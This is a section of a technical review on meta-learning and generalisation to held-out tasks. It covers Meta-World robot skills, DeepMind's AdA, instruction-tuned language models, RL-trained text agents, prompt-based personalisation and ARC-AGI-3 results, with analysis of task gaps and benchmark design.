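ML10 and ML45 each have only five held-out skills, so one skill can change the average a lot. The table shows MAML's success on each held-out skill of ML10, from the 2025 evaluation above. It also gives the average ranks of three methods, where 1 is best, from a comparison of seven methods in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025). GLiBRL is that paper's own method, and ECET is based on a transformer.

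| Held-out skill | MAML's success | Rank of MAML | Rank of GLiBRL | Rank of ECET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 42% | 2.19 | 1.48 | 4.38 |
| Sweeping an object into a target | 20% | 2.14 | 4.43 | 1.38 |
| Opening a drawer | 4% | 2.90 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Placing an object on a shelf | 0% | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| Pulling a lever | 0% | 2.57 | 3.38 | 1.71 |

Closing a door accounts for almost two thirds of MAML's total success on held-out skills. Without it, the average would be 6% instead of 13.2%. MAML did best on closing a door and on sweeping, the two held-out skills with the closest relatives in training, where it had learned to open a door, with 80% success, and practised another sweeping skill. This is consistent with transfer depending on similarity, but a handful of skills cannot show how quickly transfer declines as similarity falls.

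The ranking is just as fragile. Over all five skills, MAML has the best average rank, at 2.25 against 2.50 for GLiBRL. Without the sweeping skill, GLiBRL would have led, at 2.01 against 2.27 for MAML. The sampling problem that Setlur and colleagues found with 20 image classes is worse with five skills.

ML45 also holds out different skills, including picking objects from a bin and locking a door. DAMI's larger task gap on ML45 is therefore not evidence that training on more skills made it worse at new ones.

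In the 2025 evaluation of MAML, early progress on the held-out skills also faded as MAML specialised in the training skills. This resembles the fading that Singh and colleagues saw in transformers, although the success rate was only 13%, so there was little ability to lose.

### Two sets of rewards

Sometime after 2019, the benchmark's developers replaced its reward functions without documenting the change, and later papers compared results obtained with different versions. The original rewards were all adapted from the one for picking up and placing an object, which gave an agent that solved this skill up to about 1,200 per step. The new rewards range from 0 to 10 for all skills.

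The difference is large enough to reverse conclusions. When McLean and colleagues trained the same multi-task agent, PaCo, with each version, its success rate on ten skills was 26% with the old rewards and 74% with the new.

MAML did about equally well on held-out skills with both versions of the reward function, but RL² did far worse with the old one, matching its results in the original evaluation. McLean and colleagues think this is because RL² receives the raw rewards as part of its input, and the old version's large and uneven values make training difficult. RL²'s early reputation for generalising badly to new skills was therefore probably due partly to the scale of the rewards.

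If each skill's rewards are on a different scale, an agent can identify the skill from the size of the first few rewards, without learning anything about how to perform it. Grigsby and colleagues mention this as a reason for the newer, more even reward scale.

### A generated space of tasks

Forty-five skills may be too few. McLean and colleagues found that MAML did about equally well with 10, 25 and 45 skills, but transformers in the regression experiments needed thousands of tasks before they learned a general rule.

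DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) had billions of training tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task combines a world (a terrain with objects in it) and a game (a goal and a set of rules). For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some or all of the rules may be hidden, in which case the agent has to discover them by experiment.

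AdA is a large transformer that works on the same principle as RL². It gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory between them. It had one to six attempts during training and up to 13 in tests.

The team held out 1,000 test tasks, sampled from the same distribution as the training tasks but excluding every task in the training set. They also held out 30 single-player tasks, which they wrote by hand and chose to require many kinds of adaptation.

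On more than 80% of the sampled tasks, AdA scored higher when it had more attempts, so it was learning from its own experience. On the hand-written tasks, its median score improved with practice at least as fast as the human players' did. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so rates of improvement are a better comparison than the scores themselves.

To test how the number of training tasks affects performance, the team trained agents on either a small pool of 200 million tasks (from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) or a large pool of 25 billion (from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents of the same size did better on the test tasks after training on the large pool, especially on the harder tasks, and the larger of two networks gained more from the extra tasks. The team suggests that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool, which fits the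 higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found after enlarging a small transformer.

An agent can overfit the small pool's 200 million tasks because they are combinations that include only 4,000 worlds. AdA did not need to train on every task in the large pool. Its main run lasted 100 billion steps and each attempt takes at least 75, so it made at most 1.3 billion attempts and trained on at most about 5% of the 25 billion tasks.

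Training on many tasks was not enough. Agents trained on randomly picked tasks did much worse than agents whose training focused on tasks at the edge of their ability. The type of memory also mattered, and a plain recurrent network adapted poorly, as the LSTM did in the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues.

AdA's success is consistent with the failures on Meta-World, because the two tests hold out different things. AdA's sampled test tasks use the same kinds of objects, goals and rules as its training tasks, in new combinations. In this respect they are closer to ML1's new goals than to ML10's new skills, although they vary far more. AdA failed one hand-written task that humans could solve. It required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever occurs in XLand.

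### Training on rewards that nobody designed

Few groups can build a task space like XLand. Grigsby and colleagues point out that simulated environments are becoming easy to generate, but it is still hard to write enough reward functions for everything an agent may have to do. MetaBFM therefore trains on artificial rewards as well as designed ones.

Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of features that the network has learned to compute for a situation $s$. Any list of weights $z$ then defines a reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$, and the agent learns a policy for many values of $z$ without needing a designer's reward. In a new task, it looks for the weights that best explain the rewards $r_i$ it has received so far:

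$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)\cdot z\big)^2$$

It then follows the policy it already has for those weights. The inner step is thus a linear regression. In practice, MetaBFM uses a Bayesian version whose mean is the ridge regression estimate, and it samples around this mean to keep exploring. The same network can also ignore $z$ and work as an ordinary meta-learner that follows the rewards directly.

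A simple navigation problem shows when each mode is useful. The agent has to find a hidden goal on a circle while an unknown wind pushes it off course, and one quarter of the circle never contains a goal in training. On new goals in the other three quarters, MetaBFM performed nearly as well as an ordinary meta-learner. In the missing quarter, it performed much better than the ordinary meta-learner when it inferred $z$, and it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on only three at a time. So even a new goal can be hard if it lies outside the range of the training goals, as with the task vectors outside the cap in Goddard and colleagues' experiments.

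The designed rewards used to train a simulated walking figure covered only walking forwards. The ordinary meta-learner could not follow a new reward for crouching or walking backwards, but MetaBFM's inference mode learned both to some extent.

On ML45 with hidden goals, MetaBFM matched an ordinary meta-learner on the 45 training skills. On the five held-out skills, its success rate stayed near zero in both modes, so its task gap nearly equalled its training success rate.

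Grigsby and colleagues then replaced the rewards in all 50 environments with a new one for moving the gripper to a hidden point, always near a place the agent had visited while exploring. In inference mode, the agent improved steadily over many episodes, while in reward-following mode it stayed near chance. An unfamiliar reward alone therefore did not prevent the agent from adapting in inference mode. The held-out skills probably failed because they need movements that the agent had never learned, and estimating $z$ can only select among policies it has learned. The Meta-World results come from a single training run, so the exact success rates could change, but a different seed seems unlikely to raise success on the five held-out skills from near zero to mastery.

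## Language models on held-out tasks and new users

A simulated robot arm has a fixed list of skills, so anyone can check which ones its training left out. But a language model first learns from a vast collection of text that contains an unknown number of tasks, so researchers usually hold tasks out of a later stage of training, for which they choose the data.

### Whole task types held out in 2021

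Instruction tuning takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on many datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test a cluster, they trained a copy of a 137-billion-parameter model on the other clusters. They counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included no dataset from any cluster it belonged to. The resulting models, called FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both received an instruction and no examples.

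That test has no support set, since the model has to infer the task from the instruction. In another test, which is closer to $E_{\text{novel}}$, the researchers added up to 16 examples of the new task to the prompt, and scores rose in every cluster they tested.

They also varied the number of training clusters from one to seven and tested on three others. Adding sentiment analysis made little difference, but average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every other addition and had not levelled off at seven. The researchers added clusters in only one order, from most datasets to fewest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having more clusters from the effect of particular clusters.

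Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the roughly 40 training tasks filled the smaller models' capacity.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) found otherwise in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their model T0 has 11 billion parameters, but even a 3-billion-parameter version improved on held-out tasks. They suggest that a different kind of pretraining and more varied instructions may explain the different result. T0's training left out four task types: language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets of these types, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger.

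Increasing T0's training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55 raised its median score on all five datasets compared at each step. The added datasets covered task types that the first version had held out, so by the end only natural language inference was still unseen.

Neither paper compares these results with the same model's accuracy on new examples of the task types it was trained on, so the size of the task gap is unknown. Webson and colleagues scored the model on such examples, but used the scores to choose which version to keep.

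### Environments left out of reinforcement learning

More recent work trains language models as agents that read a description of their situation, write an action and receive a new description. If each environment is a task and the assignments within it are datapoints, the task gap is easy to measure.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate agent in each of five text environments: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). Every agent started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was tested in all five environments. In the table, "trained elsewhere" is the average score of the four agents trained in the other environments.

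| Test environment | Before training | Trained elsewhere | Trained there | Task gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 32.5 | 86.5 | 54 points |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 31.1 | 46.1 | 15 points |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 37.8 | 80.9 | 43 points |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 25.1 | 92.0 | 67 points |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 11 points |

Each row compares agents in the same environment, so differences in difficulty between environments do not affect the gap. Training added 41 points on average in the environment where the agent trained and 3.4 points in the others.

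Harder assignments in a familiar environment were much less of a problem. Training only on easy WebShop assignments raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Transfer depended on what the environments had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the agent's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both environments require good search queries. Training on BabyAI lowered the score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on this list, which resembles learner overfitting.

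*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training in WebShop raised its success there from 34.4% to 58.0% but cut its success in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%. For the same pair of environments, Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent lost about two points and a smaller one gained ten, so the effect must also depend on the model and the details of training.

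Some of the losses that Liu and colleagues measured came from forgetting rather than failure on novel tasks. Their model could hardly do WebShop or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) at first, so they gave one version preliminary practice in WebShop only and trained another on recorded attempts in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Reinforcement learning in any one environment then lowered the second version's success in every other, but only Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was new to it. Its success at Sokoban fell from 14.1% to between 9% and 12%, while the first version did slightly better at Sokoban after training in other environments.

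As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in about half of the training episodes. This raised success in ALFWorld after WebShop training from 10.8% to 17.8%, still well below the original 25.8%.

Training in many environments is more promising. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (*RLVE*, 2025) wrote 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. They reserved 50 kinds for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four language models they tried became more accurate on the held-out kinds each time the number of training kinds increased. One program can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data cannot explain why training on a single kind did worst.

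The 50 kinds were novel tasks, but they were a random selection from the same collection as the training tasks. There is also some evidence of generalisation beyond that collection. Training on all 400 kinds raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's earlier training instead added 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computation.

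*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to meta-learning. The researchers wanted a model to learn from feedback within a conversation without changing its weights. They wrote ten groups of tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and murder mysteries. Twenty questions, for example, had 1,499 secret topics for training and 367 others for testing. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 22,500 of its own recorded attempts, teaching it to prefer the successful ones. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning with fresh attempts.

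After training on all ten groups, the model's average success on new tasks from those groups rose by 47% in relative terms. The researchers then left one group out of training at a time. When they left out bandit problems, in which a player finds the best of several gambles by trying them, success on these still rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. The bandit group has only one test task, so this gain is weak evidence about bandit problems in general. Success on Mastermind hardly improved when it was left out.

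### A shared prompt for new users

Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) study personalisation in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, treating each user as a separate task. They tested predictions of which of 15 categories a user would give a news article and how many stars, from 1 to 5, a user would give in a product review.

The language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, stays frozen, so only its input can change. In the inner step, it reads a shared instruction and up to 24 of the user's past choices, then writes a short persona containing a summary of preferences, a few examples and a few rules. It then answers queries with the persona at the start of the prompt. The shared instruction takes the place of the weights $\theta$, and meta-training consists of rewriting it.

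The method, MUSE, starts from a handwritten instruction. In each round, it tries an instruction on four of 40 training users, shows the model the resulting mistakes, and prompts it to write a better version. If the new version does no worse on those four users, MUSE scores it on 30 further users. Finally, it applies the version with the best score on the 30, unchanged, to 200 new users.

| Input to the frozen model | Category accuracy | Mean rating error, in stars |
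|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Persona from a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Persona from a standard fixed instruction | 74.5% | 0.450 |
| Persona from MUSE's starting instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Persona from MUSE's final instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Persona from an instruction evolved on mismatched users | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| The user's 20 most relevant past choices | 79.0% | 0.250 |

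Meta-training did not improve on the instruction it started from. The difference in accuracy is well within what chance could produce, though the 95% interval includes gains of up to 4.5 points. Adding training users did not clearly help either. Accuracy was 74.0% with 10 users, 77.5% with 20 and 75.5% with 40.

The frozen model can still adapt to new users. Directly showing it 20 of a user's past choices cut the rating error to 0.250, significantly lower than with MUSE's persona. A short persona probably leaves out details such as how strict the user is.

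#### Known users and new users

Byrne and colleagues report no scores for the 40 training users, so the study does not measure a task gap. The nearest figure is the 84.6% accuracy for the 30 users used to select the instruction, which is 8 points higher than for the new users. Byrne and colleagues attribute most of this difference to selection, since picking the best of several scores favours those that are high by chance. But the questions also differ, because those for the 30 users come from their past choices, while each new user contributes one separate test question.

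The starting instruction's score on the same 30 users would be a useful comparison, because MUSE began with that instruction rather than selecting it. The paper lists selection and test scores for nine evolved instructions but not for the starting one.

The missing scores also matter for the paper's title, because the published results fit two explanations. The final instruction may have helped the training users but not the new ones, which would be a failure to transfer. Or it may have helped neither group, in which case there was no benefit to transfer and the problem lies in the optimisation.

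#### Giving users the wrong support sets

Byrne and colleagues tested whether the score that guides MUSE depends on the user's own examples by giving each of the 30 selection users a persona built from someone else's history. This is similar to changing the labels in an object's support set to detect memorisation. Accuracy was 83.3% with the right history and 80.0% with the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the score does not depend on whether the history belongs to the user, so no optimiser could use it to learn adaptation.

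The test is too small to support that conclusion. It used two queries per user, or 60 in all, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of almost 12. In the larger sample of 200 new users, accuracy was 66.5% with a persona from a random other user and between 74.0% and 77.5% with personas from the user's own history, so using the right history does appear to matter.

A score can also depend on the history but barely help in choosing an instruction. If the starting instruction already extracts most of what a persona can hold, better and worse versions of it will score almost the same, which would explain the lack of improvement equally well.

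#### How far one frozen model supports the conclusion

Byrne and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on two kinds of prediction. They argue that the score itself is insensitive to the user's history, so changing the model would not help. But the score is the accuracy of the model's answers, and a model that makes better use of a persona would lose more accuracy when given a wrong one.

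The same model also wrote the personas and rewrote the instruction, so a weakness in any of these roles could have limited MUSE's performance. The search was short, with a budget of 120 trial runs. The study is good evidence that this procedure adds little to a reasonable handwritten instruction for this model. It does not show that meta-learning across users fails in general, and it did not test methods that train weights.

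### When a language model's task is new

A language model's pretraining text should arguably count as meta-training data, because the model can learn tasks from it. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to labelled training data for question answering. FLAN and T0 held out task types from instruction tuning but not from pretraining.

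The boundary between tasks is also unclear. Wei and colleagues considered paraphrase recognition and language inference so similar that they never trained on one when testing the other. Webson and colleagues trained T0 on paraphrase recognition and still counted language inference as held out. By FLAN's stricter rule, T0's success on language inference would not be success on an unseen task. Tajwar and colleagues call each secret topic in twenty questions a task, so a new topic is a novel task by their definition but only a new datapoint if the whole game is one task.

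*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) calls environments "unseen" if they are outside a model's pretraining text, and gives Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake as examples. Reinforcement learning on these games slightly raised success on a single try but lowered the chance that at least one of several tries would succeed. In WebShop and ALFWorld, training greatly raised that chance. The contrast suggests that training mostly reinforced solutions the model could already find. It is doubtful that the games are outside the pretraining text, because people have written about Sudoku and Sokoban for decades.

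Researchers have three main checks, none of them complete:

- **Searching the training text for test examples.** Both 2021 teams did this. Wei and colleagues found no sign that overlap had much effect on their results. A search can find copies of test questions, but it cannot show that a model has never practised that type of question.
- **Using tasks written after the training text was collected.** T0's original text dates from 2019, and researchers were still assembling BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tasks, in 2021. T0 or a version of it with more training datasets beat all the baseline models on 13 of 14 BIG-bench tasks. But a recent task can have an old form, and BIG-bench includes logic grid puzzles.
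- **Keeping the test tasks private.** This prevents a model from learning the answers, though developers can still train it on similar tasks.

### Current models on private tasks

The agents in these experiments are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The largest current models are far more capable and can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games.

The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as a test of adapting on the fly to new interactive environments. The environments are games, and players are not told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a "semi-private" set of these games in September 2026. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so such a set cannot stay completely private.

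The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. The 62.7% came with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. A harness can supply better memory, but its designers can also build in knowledge of how the games work, in which case they have done part of the adaptation themselves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter from its provider.

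The ARC Prize competitions test novelty more strictly, because the winning systems can run offline and developers never need to receive the private tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the best private score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

These tests measure performance on novel tasks without a matching score on familiar ones, so they usually cannot give a task gap. A score of 100% is an exception, because no score on familiar tasks could be higher. GPT-6.2 Astra made no errors on the novel games, so its task gap there cannot be above zero.
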